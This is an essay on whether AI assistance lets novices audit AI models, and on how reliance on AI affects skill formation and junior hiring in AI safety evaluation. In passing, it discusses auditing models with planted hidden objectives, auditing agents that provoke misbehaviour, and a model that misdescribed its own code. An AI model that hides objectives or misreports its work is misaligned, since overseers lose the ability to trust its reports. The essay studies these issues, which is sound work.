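AI may also give less warning of its mistakes than it once did. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond note that the support assistant sometimes made no suggestion when it had too few examples of a problem to learn from. The human agent then knew to look elsewhere. Current models usually offer an answer even when the problem is unfamiliar.

Judging work is often easier than producing it. IG's marketing specialists could improve articles they would have struggled to write. A newcomer can also follow a written list of checks, or ask a second AI to criticise the first one's work, and this will probably catch a lot of mistakes. The newcomer still has to decide which criticisms are serious. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults in the agent's papers, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. A newcomer who wasn't sure whether a criticism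 was fatal might well do the same.

### Easy access and overloaded reviewers

Newcomers can already join the discussion about AI evaluation quickly. One former product manager took an introductory course and, about a month after starting to learn about the field, published a critique of automated alignment evaluations such as Petri's. Petri's free software and public documentation made this possible even without help from AI.

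The critique identifies unreliable scoring by judge models as potentially the largest risk, and the wide differences between judges in Anthropic's tests of Bloom support that concern. Its main proposal is to have several models score the same evaluation to show where they disagree. The author had spent three and a half years supporting a company's programme of online experiments, and found that experience with noisy scores and false positives carried over well. This newcomer's background was closer to that of the marketing specialists in the IG experiment than to that of the software developers.

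After a month, the author still hadn't tested the proposals or spoken to people who use Petri, and had found but not fully analysed the paper in which Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems can share blind spots. Their argument is directly relevant to the proposal, because several judges that miss the same thing will all agree. The author acknowledges these limits and warns that the ideas may not be new. With an AI assistant, a less candid newcomer could have published something longer and more confident, and only a reader who knew the field would have noticed what was missing.

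arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal review, has found that expert readers' time is limited. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026 and generated almost 9,000 support requests that month. In October, arXiv temporarily limited each author to two new papers a month while it works out better rules and tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up much of the volunteer moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks.

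arXiv had also made it harder for unknown authors to get in. Gault reports that new authors once needed only an academic email address, but since January 2026 they have needed an endorsement from an existing author. Employers and regulators might respond to a flood of AI-assisted audits in the same way.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science people can publish to the time moderators have, just when AI lets researchers get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The same objection would apply to safety reports, since a cap would hold back newcomers equally whether their findings were real or false alarms. But a developer or regulator with hundreds of reports would need some way to choose among them, and checking even one finding may mean rerunning the test.

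### The trial that nobody has run

Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing AI-assisted novices with experts on a complete safety audit. Researchers could take most of the design for one from earlier studies.

The trial would compare novices with and without AI, experts with and without AI, and AI working alone. The researchers would randomly choose which novices and experts got AI. They would recruit novices from several fields to test whether the distance between a novice's field and the task matters, as it seemed to at IG. Everyone would have the same access to the target models, because the teams that searched for Anthropic's hidden objective differed in access as well as skill.

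Each participant would have perhaps a week to audit several models. Some models would have a planted problem, like those in AuditBench. Others would be harmless but misbehave in minor ways, like the ones that confused the auditing agent in Anthropic's saboteur exercise. Without these harmless models, a participant could get a perfect score by flagging every model. The researchers would also plant faults in the tools, such as an auditing agent that provokes refusals or a judge model that misreads one kind of transcript. These faults would distinguish participants who can only run an audit from those who can also tell when it has gone wrong.

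Participants would carry out a complete audit, starting from a decision an official has to make, choosing which threats to test, writing a report and answering written questions about it. As in Hong and colleagues' trial, the researchers would register their main measures in advance, and the assessors wouldn't know who had used AI. The assessors would score a report's accuracy separately from how convincing it was, because Alibaba's customers gave higher ratings without getting better solutions. They would also record how long each report took to check, to find out whether novices saved experts' time or took up more of it.

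Recruiting enough experts would be difficult. Suppose novices with AI reach the right conclusion 60% of the time and experts 80%. A simple trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. TasteVal recruited 24 experts, and 28 took part in Anthropic's study of automated researchers. At TasteVal's average cost of $9,123 per expert attempt, 80 experts would cost about $730,000. If each person audited several models, the trial would need fewer people, but not proportionally fewer, because one person's results tend to be similar.

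A test of whether AI lowers the barrier needs to compare novices with AI and experts with AI against the AI working alone. If all three did equally well, neither group would be adding anything to the accuracy of the audit, and the result would not show that the barrier had fallen. The evidence would be much stronger if novices with AI came close to the experts and clearly beat the AI alone. A second audit without AI, some months later, would show whether the novices had learned to do any of the work themselves.

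## What relying on AI does to the skills a newcomer builds

A newcomer who audits a model well with AI's help may be unable to do any of the work without it. The experiments with support agents, writers and consultants provide little evidence of this either way, because they mostly measured work people did while they still had the tool.

What evaluators can do without AI matters even though they will nearly always have it, because part of their job is to check AI's work, and a second AI may share the first one's blind spots.

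### Fifty-two developers and an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the most relevant trial. The participants were 52 professional or freelance programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for writing programs that do several things at once.

Each participant had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs. One was a timer that had to keep printing while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and had to handle missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. All participants then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding faults in Trio code, reading the code and understanding the ideas behind it. They knew a quiz was coming, but Shen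 and Tamkin had asked them to work as fast as they could and paid them all the same $150.

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this could easily be due to chance.

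The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which is worrying for evaluation because debugging is the part of the quiz most like working out why a test went wrong. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI got better at debugging because they had more practice. These developers typically ran into three errors during the task, while those with AI ran into one. Many of their errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so they had to understand it to continue.

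Developers at every level of experience scored lower with AI, so knowing how to program didn't keep people from learning less about something new. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years.

The result on speed depends more on the details of the task. In a pilot with 20 people, those with AI finished significantly faster, partly because some of those without it got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints, and most of the speed advantage disappeared in the main trial. The gap in quiz scores was even larger in the pilot than in the main trial.

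### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the developers' screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 who had AI into six patterns of AI use. The last column of the table gives a similar habit in evaluation work, extrapolated from the trial.

| What the developer did | People | Average minutes | Quiz score | A similar habit in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from the AI, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% | Let a judge model score the transcripts, then ask why it flagged one and check the answer against the text |
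| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% | Ask an agent for a scenario and its reason for each detail |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% | Ask how models recognise tests, then write the scenario and read the transcripts unaided |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% | Run an auditing agent and copy its scores into the report |
| Began with questions, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% | Read a few transcripts carefully, then accept the judge's scores for the rest |
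| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% | Have an agent keep repairing a strange scenario until the results look normal |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. The overall average of 50% therefore describes hardly anyone, since about half the group learned as much as they would have without AI and the other half learned far less.

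More time and effort didn't guarantee more learning. The developers who kept asking the AI to fix their errors took the longest and scored the lowest. Those who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it. The two people with the highest scores worked almost exactly like those who had the AI write everything, except that they asked follow-up questions. In all three of the more successful patterns, developers used the AI to understand the problem, while in the other three they used it mainly to get it solved.

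Suppose a newcomer runs into the problem AISI had, where a mathematics task turned into a homework task. If they see unexpected refusals and tell an agent to adjust the scenario until the refusals stop, they may end up with a better test without knowing what was wrong with the old one. If they instead ask what the auditing agent changed, and compare its version with the original instruction, they may learn that an agent told to look for misbehaviour can provoke it. They could then watch for this in the next audit.

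Asking for an explanation only helps if the newcomer checks it, since a model can misdescribe its own work, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with its code. A programmer who misunderstands Trio often gets an error message within seconds, but an evaluator usually gets no warning after misunderstanding a transcript. The kind of errors that seem to have taught the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study so much are therefore less likely to surface in evaluation work unless someone looks for them.

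### How far the trial can be trusted

The evidence that AI reduced learning is much stronger than the evidence that the six patterns affected it. Shen and Tamkin assigned access to the AI at random, but the developers chose how to use it, and each pattern is based on two to seven people. Developers who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. Anthropic doesn't claim that the patterns caused the scores.

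The trial also quizzed developers immediately after one short task, so it doesn't show what they remembered a month later. They had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had depended on it. Some of what they missed may also matter less as tools improve. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of the quiz because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax. For evaluators, knowing how to build a test environment by hand may become less valuable, but they will probably still need to know how an environment can mislead them.

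GPT-4o is an old model, and current coding agents do far more without being asked. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning further, because they leave people even less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 54 computer science students, who had to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which is also an old model.

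The students with the agent produced better programs and finished sooner, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot to help, the students who had used the agent did little better than the others, even though they started from better programs.

With the AI agent, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but understood it less well. An employer who looks only at a newcomer's finished audits could miss a similar gap in understanding. Students who used the agent rated their own understanding lower but still preferred the agent, so people can't be relied on to choose the tool that teaches them more.

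Balepur and colleagues also compared ways of using the agent. Students who approved its changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, and those who let changes through automatically answered 62%, though the first group also tended to know more beforehand. The six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64%, no better than those who pasted the task's requirements into their prompts. These groups are small and some students belong to more than one, but their scores are a reason to doubt that explanations alone preserve learning. Students who translated the requirements into technical instructions, which meant working out part of the solution themselves, did better, at 74%.

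### What is left when the AI is gone

People can lose the ability AI gave them without becoming worse than they were before. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped non-technical consultants do data science. The consultants could no longer do it when they lost access, and Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which people wrote better posts and emails with AI but kept none of the improvement when they later worked alone. A newcomer in this position has to start from the beginning if the tool fails or needs checking.

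Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found signs that using AI can also leave people worse off than if they had never had it. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

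To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers in this experiment dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass this screen by copying its answers. The second experiment therefore tested everyone without AI first. The gap in problems solved shrank, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI again solved fewer problems (76% against 89%) and skipped more (8% against 1%). So the evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is weaker than the evidence that they do worse afterwards.

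As in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the way people used AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use AI, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

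Persistence seems to matter in auditing, since one team spent 31 hours finding the objective that Anthropic had hidden in a model. But sessions of about 15 minutes on school exercises, for a fixed payment, are weak evidence about how long a professional will keep looking. Liu, Christian and colleagues don't know whether the effects would last even a few hours or would grow with daily use.

### Why trials of AI tutors disagree

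These experiments tested assistants that readily give answers. Software designed to teach might do better, and three trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes used Google's AI tutor in half of their mathematics lessons. They introduced each topic, had pairs of pupils work with the tutor, and then led a discussion. These classes improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. About three-quarters of the tutor's messages contained guiding questions, and only 2% gave a solution outright. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the exams.

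*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools who were behind in mathematics. Some practised with Khan Academy, an online learning platform, and its AI tutor, which asks questions instead of giving answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for the same practice without an AI tutor. The tutor probably added little because pupils seldom used it. The typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

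The third trial covered 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a large American public university. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that access to a GPT-4o tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when they compared sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but this was less certain. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. If those counted towards the final grade, some of the drop may reflect missed work as well as weaker understanding. Nearly three-quarters of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, while 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

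A larger trial had the opposite result. In Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, instructors built AI tools for their own courses, including coaches, practice tests and role-playing exercises. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their classes. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the university trial where grades fell, instructors also chose their tutor's materials and whether it gave direct instruction. Most instructors in Li and colleagues' trial made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer. That may have mattered more, but the trial was too small to compare designs.

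However, making people work alone first doesn't always help. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam. Students with the tutor did better than those with only a textbook, and those who could use it from the start did better than those who first had to read by themselves. Reading alone first may be less useful than attempting a problem alone first. These students also had a reward for doing well in the exam, which gave them a reason to use the tutor to learn.

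### When AI teaches and when it replaces learning

AI can teach. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study. Trials of AI tutoring differ too much in students' ages, subjects and software to isolate one cause of success, but people seem to learn most from AI when they have to do some of the reasoning themselves and have a reason to care whether they understand. When they only need to finish the task, they tend to let AI do the thinking. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in a course on mathematical proof, students with earlier access to AI got higher homework marks but did no better on an exam without it.

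Relying on AI is a problem for learning on the job, because an employer usually wants the task finished. *Agents That Teach* (2026) is about the incidental learning that coding agents remove. A developer fixing a bug used to search for answers, read explanations and compare solutions, and learned from this without setting out to. A new evaluator learns in the same way by reading transcripts to weed out false alarms, and may stop reading them if a judge model becomes good enough to do the sorting.

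The optimists can reply that AI lets a beginner practise far more. Even if each of twenty quick evaluations taught only a tenth as much as one slow one, the newcomer would learn twice as much. This calculation holds only if the newcomer learns something different from each evaluation. Copying twenty sets of scores would teach very little, and a newcomer who, like the technology specialists at IG, can't tell good AI output from bad could repeat the same mistake twenty times. Shen and Tamkin's trial doesn't test whether extra practice makes up for learning less each time, because AI saved its participants hardly any time.

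An organisation could help newcomers learn by having them score a batch of transcripts and write down their reasons before they see the judge model's scores. They could then ask the judge to explain each disagreement and check its explanation against the transcript. Some of the transcripts should come from models with planted behaviours, like those in AuditBench, so that newcomers can find out when they and the judge are both wrong. An occasional audit without AI would show whether they were improving, though it would need supervision. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, about a quarter of the people told not to use AI used it despite a warning.

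Nobody has tested this arrangement on evaluators, and it would slow them down. At ten minutes each, 30 transcripts would take five hours, and a team with a model release approaching would be tempted to leave them to the judge. An experienced colleague would also have to settle some disagreements, so the arrangement saves less of senior staff's time than having newcomers work alone with an AI tutor.

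## How fewer junior jobs now could mean fewer experts later

Newcomers can only learn evaluation on the job if someone hires them. Across the American economy, employers have been hiring fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (1 − 0.89/1.10).

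The gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025 and has widened steadily since, mainly because employers hire fewer of them, not because more of them leave or lose their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment fell for young workers in occupations that depend on codified knowledge and rose for experienced workers in those that depend on tacit knowledge. The declines occurred mostly where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to help with their work.

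If evaluation follows the same pattern, an evaluator who has seen many tests go wrong is in a stronger position than a graduate who has read AISI's checklists but never run an audit.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before people used generative AI widely, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Education may stand in for some other cause, or AI may be replacing what young people learn in formal education.

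However, a review from Brookings, an American think tank, calls the evidence inconclusive and describes claims about harm to particular groups as premature. It cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found in survey data that unemployment rose less for workers in occupations more exposed to AI. It also cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and attribute the decline to rising interest rates.

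The review covers the 2025 version of the payroll study. Since then, the gap has kept widening, long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Interest rates alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. AI is a plausible cause of part of it, but nobody has established how much.

### Few openings for beginners in AI safety

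Beginners also find few openings in AI safety. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only about four (6%) counted as early-career, meaning that the title included a word like "intern" or "fellow" or the advertisement asked for at most two years' experience. Another 46% had senior titles. Only 11 advertisements gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four.

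The count includes jobs such as chief of staff, so it describes AI safety organisations as a whole, not evaluators specifically. It also leaves out jobs that organisations fill through personal contacts. Because it covers a single day, it shows that junior openings were scarce but can't show the decline that the word "cliff" in the title suggests.

Junior jobs may be scarce for a reason that doesn't depend on AI. Employers and funders told MATS Research in interviews that there is a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, most of whom are already experienced. The shortage sustains itself because the field has too few experts to train new ones.

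The interviewees said AI is making this worse by raising the standard for new employees, because juniors often accept bad AI-written code that senior engineers would correct. Organisations still want people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. But most of the technical organisations expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the work of running experiments.

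Neither the interviews nor the count shows that AI caused the scarcity. Small organisations with overworked senior staff would struggle to take on juniors even without AI. The interviewees were also partly making predictions, and MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate the predictions in its 2024 report were. Brookings warns that companies under pressure to show they use AI have a reason to overstate its role in their hiring decisions. That pressure may be weaker at nonprofits and is presumably stronger at AI companies.

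The people MATS interviewed suggested several remedies. Some wanted longer trials, because a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but test four or five times as many candidates. Interviewees also asked for standard written evaluations from mentors of qualities such as research taste and independence. For engineers, they suggested practice on large shared codebases like those at AI companies.

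Most of these ideas would help employers choose among candidates who are already good, which is worth doing, especially for the sake of candidates without the right contacts. But better selection doesn't create more positions, and a four-week trial teaches less than a year of supervised work. Only the codebase practice is mainly training, and it would work best if experienced engineers could review what the newcomers write. None of these ideas directly gives senior staff more time to mentor.

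### Why employers may automate too much junior work

An organisation that gives junior work to AI may benefit itself but harm its field. Ide (2026), an economist, explains why in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. In his model, people spend the first half of their career as novices and the second half as experts. An expert's work includes routine tasks, which either novices or machines can do. Novices who work beside an expert pick up the expert's tacit knowledge, then become experts themselves.

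Junior employees become more capable by doing their work. The employer gets the finished work, but most of the benefit of the learning goes to the employee, through higher earnings later. So when a machine can do the work more cheaply, the employer has little reason to consider the learning that would be lost.

Novices could in principle make up the difference by working for less, and Ide points out that junior bankers and lawyers already accept very long hours for the chance to work with leading practitioners. But wages can't fall below zero, and novices without savings can't pay an employer to take them on. They also can't easily borrow the money, because a lender can't verify tacit knowledge or repossess it.

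As an invented example, suppose a junior evaluator offers to read transcripts for free. Supervising the junior would take $40,000 worth of an expert's time over a year, while an AI system could do the reading for $30,000. By using AI, the employer saves $10,000, but the junior misses out on experience that would have added $100,000 to their later earnings. The junior would gladly pay the employer the $10,000 difference to get the job, but doesn't have the money.

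In the June 2026 version of the paper, automation can do harm even if the total number of junior jobs stays the same. The best experts need fewer novices, so some novices work for weaker experts, learn less, and later become weaker mentors themselves. In AI evaluation, a newcomer who would have joined the AISI team that noticed the homework problem might instead join a group that copies an auditing agent's scores into its reports, and employment figures would be the same either way.

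Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues as evidence that it matters who a beginner works with. The researchers used office closures and later return-to-office rules at a large company to compare engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with those who didn't. Younger engineers in the first group received more feedback and later wrote better code. This supports the value of mentoring, but it isn't evidence that AI is separating juniors from good mentors, and Ide says direct evidence on that is scarce.

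AI could also spread knowledge faster if it reduces the time an expert needs to supervise each project, because the expert can then run more projects and take on more novices in total. New kinds of junior work would have the same effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, possibly because experts' attention is limited however good their tools are. In AI safety, where employers already say that mentors' time is the main constraint, a tool that halved the time needed to supervise a junior could help a lot.

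The model assumes that all routine tasks are equally instructive, but fixing the same broken test environment for the tenth time teaches very little. In an extension, Ide allows for tasks that teach nothing, and in the earlier version he notes that automating these could save money without slowing growth. An employer who wants to protect learning therefore has to know which tasks provide it. Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that finding and fixing one's own errors is one of them.

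### Estimating the lost growth

Ide estimated the cost to the whole economy in the version of December 2025. The June 2026 version is newer and keeps the central argument, but it uses a different model, so the formula and figures here come from the December one. If AI permanently takes over part of the work that novices do, annual growth in output per person falls by

Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

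The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Ide's 30% case |
|---|---|---|
| Δg | Fall in annual growth, in percentage points | The result |
| g | Annual growth before automation | 0.02 |
| a | Share of novices' tasks that AI takes over | 0.30 |
| x | Share of growth that comes from people learning existing knowledge, as opposed to new ideas | 0.65 |
| θ | How much the best experts stand out from the rest (a higher value means more exceptional experts) | 0.5 |
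| T | Years a person spends as a novice, and again as an expert | 20 |

With these values, 1/θ is 2 and x squared is 0.4225. Multiplying that by 0.30 gives about 0.127, and subtracting the result from 1 leaves 0.873. Raising this to the power 0.5/20 gives 0.99662, so the expression in square brackets is 0.00338. Multiplying by 102 gives a loss of about 0.345 percentage points a year, so growth falls from 2% to about 1.65%.

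This small effect accumulates. In the same scenario, Ide assumes that adopting AI gives output a one-off boost of 7% in 2035. Slower learning cancels the boost by 2055, and by 2100 output is about 14% lower than it would have been without AI. If the junior jobs disappear for only one 20-year generation and then return, growth recovers, but by then the lost knowledge has offset almost exactly the whole 7% boost.

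The result depends heavily on the inputs. If AI takes over 5% of novices' tasks, the loss is about 0.05 points. If AI takes over 30% and θ is 0.28, a value from another study, the loss is about 0.1 points. The 65% figure for x is especially uncertain. Ide took the midpoint of two estimates of how much growth comes from knowledge spreading between countries, then doubled it, assuming that knowledge spreading within a country matters just as much.

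Ide calls the calculation an illustration, not a forecast. It leaves out new ideas that AI contributes and what novices learn from each other. The 0.345 points also can't be applied to AI safety, which doesn't have 150 years of steady growth to start from. The explanation of why employers neglect learning applies better, except that donors already fund training that newcomers couldn't buy for themselves, through MATS's fellowships. Ide's suggested policies include subsidies for mentoring and training, which would do the same on a larger scale.

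### AI assistants and the incentive to learn

In the December version, Ide also considers AI assistants that help experts with the hard part of their work. An expert can pay to use an assistant, and then performs at the assistant's skill level or their own, whichever is higher. This helps people who learned too little as novices. In the worst case, where novices hardly learn from experts any more, output settles at the AI's level instead of falling to that of an untrained person.

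The assistant also gives novices less reason to learn through years of poorly paid work beside an expert if they expect AI to bring them up to level *z* later. Fewer people then want to train with experts, in addition to experts offering fewer places because of automation. For some values in the model, the assistant alone turns steady growth into stagnation.

This happens because the assistant's advice is opaque. An expert who follows it can't pass on the reasons behind it, so a novice watching the expert learns only to ask the AI. If people could understand the reasons, novices would learn them from experts as usual, and the effect would disappear. Ide therefore recommends making AI systems easier to interpret.

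Explanations may help evaluators less than they help people in the model. AI assistants can misdescribe their own work, and in the trials of coding assistants, asking for an explanation didn't reliably lead to understanding. Evaluators also can't rely entirely on the assistant's level *z*, because part of their job is to measure that level and find where the assistant goes wrong.

In Ide's most worrying scenario, AI improves quickly, people stop learning from each other, and AI then improves more slowly than human knowledge would have. By then, nobody has the expertise to continue the work, and training new experts takes a generation. If AI instead keeps improving faster than people would have, he accepts that it becomes the better source of growth.

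### A shortage that takes years to appear

A calculation with invented numbers shows how long people in a field could go without noticing the problem. Suppose there are 300 expert evaluators, and 45 of them (15%) leave each year. Sixty juniors start each year, and 45 of them (three-quarters) become experts after four years, so the number of experts stays at 300.

Now suppose employers halve the intake to 30 juniors a year because AI can do the junior work. For four years nothing happens to the number of experts, because the people qualifying started before the cut. From the fifth year, only 22.5 new experts arrive each year, on average, while 15% of the existing ones still leave. The number of experts at the end of year *t*, from year four onwards, is

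E = 150 + 150 × 0.85^(*t* − 4).

| End of year | Experts |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 300 |
| 5 | 278 |
| 6 | 258 |
| 8 | 228 |
| 10 | 207 |
| 14 | 180 |
| 20 | 161 |

The number eventually approaches 150, where the 15% who leave equal the 22.5 who arrive.

The first four years might even look like a success, because experts have fewer juniors to supervise and more time for audits, and the organisation saves on salaries. If employers notice the shortfall at the end of year five and immediately go back to hiring 60 juniors, those juniors won't be experts until year ten. The number of experts therefore keeps falling until the end of year nine, when it reaches about 217. Ten years later, it is still only about 284.

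The need for mentors makes recovery harder. At the start, the field took on one new junior a year for every five experts. In year nine, an intake of 60 would mean one new junior for every 3.6 experts. If mentors were already at their limit at the start, as MATS's interviewees say they are now, the field couldn't take on 60 juniors without teaching them less well.

Better training would only partly make up for the smaller intake. Even if AI tutoring turned every junior into an expert, an intake of 30 a year would sustain only 200 experts. Keeping experts longer would do more. If only 7.5% left each year, 22.5 new experts a year would sustain 300. A field that is cutting its junior intake therefore has a strong reason to find out why its experts leave.

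The example is too pessimistic because it assumes that every expert starts as a junior in the field. An experienced security tester who switches fields might need one year of training instead of four. MATS Research reports that AI companies already move engineers from elsewhere in the company into many of the jobs that put safety research into practice. But those engineers first had to learn software engineering, which is one of the fields most exposed to AI. If every field expects to hire people trained in another, they could all run short of experts at about the same time.

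The example also counts experts rather than the work they do. If AI doubled what each expert could accomplish, 150 experts could do as much as 300 did before. That would be enough if the amount of work stayed the same, but the same advances in AI may also increase the number and complexity of systems to evaluate.

### What happened when audit firms adopted AI

Financial auditors, who check companies' accounts, offer a precedent because they have traditionally trained their juniors on routine work. In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) used employees' CVs to measure how much the 36 largest American audit firms had invested in AI. They also interviewed 17 partners at the eight largest firms, who said that firms used AI mainly to improve quality, and secondly to improve efficiency.

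Quality seemed to improve. Fedyk and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with a 5.0% lower likelihood that a client would later have to correct its published accounts and a 0.9% drop in fees. It was also associated with a 3.6% fall in the number of accounting employees after three years and a 7.1% fall after four. These figures compare firms that invested more with firms that invested less, so they don't by themselves show that AI caused the differences.

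In an article for ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, researchers report the opposite effect on staffing. They analysed more than 400,000 American auditors' CVs and found that audit offices that adopted AI increased their number of auditors compared with offices that didn't, mainly at junior and mid-level. They attribute this to AI taking over routine tasks, which let teams take on more clients.

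The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Fedyk and colleagues measured AI investment across a whole firm, because firms develop AI centrally, and their results were much weaker when they measured it office by office. The other study tracked when each office began hiring people with AI skills. An office could gain clients and staff from other offices while the firm as a whole employed fewer people. Busy offices might also be the ones that choose to adopt AI.

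Interviews with 27 audit professionals in Canada suggest that junior auditors' work has changed even where their jobs remain. According to the University of Waterloo's *Automation isn't replacing auditors, it's rewriting the job description*, software now does the data entry and cross-checking that used to fill a junior's first years. Firms still need juniors but expect them to interpret complicated data and ask deeper questions from the start. MATS's interviewees described much the same change in AI safety. The change could benefit juniors by giving them interesting work sooner, provided someone teaches them what juniors used to learn from the routine work.

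The precedent is mildly encouraging, since firms seem to have improved their audits without losing anything like half their staff. But the AI that Fedyk and colleagues studied predates today's models and could do much less of a junior's job. The law also requires companies to have their accounts audited, so audit firms have dependable work, whereas demand for AI evaluation depends more on what funders and developers choose to pay for. Autor and Thompson's theory implies that cheaper work protects jobs only if customers buy enough more of it. We also can't tell from staff numbers whether juniors who skipped the routine work became good partners, which takes many years to find out.

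### If AI replaces researchers first

A shortage of future experts may not matter if AI soon does their work too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "superhuman AI researcher" to mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that this will probably happen in 2027. A junior who starts in January 2027 and needs four years of training would become an expert in 2031.

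The forecast relies largely on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, but they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

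The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in a year. In the spring, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed, before the large jump in November. Each of these changes brought the date closer, so the revisions are not a good reason to dismiss the forecast.

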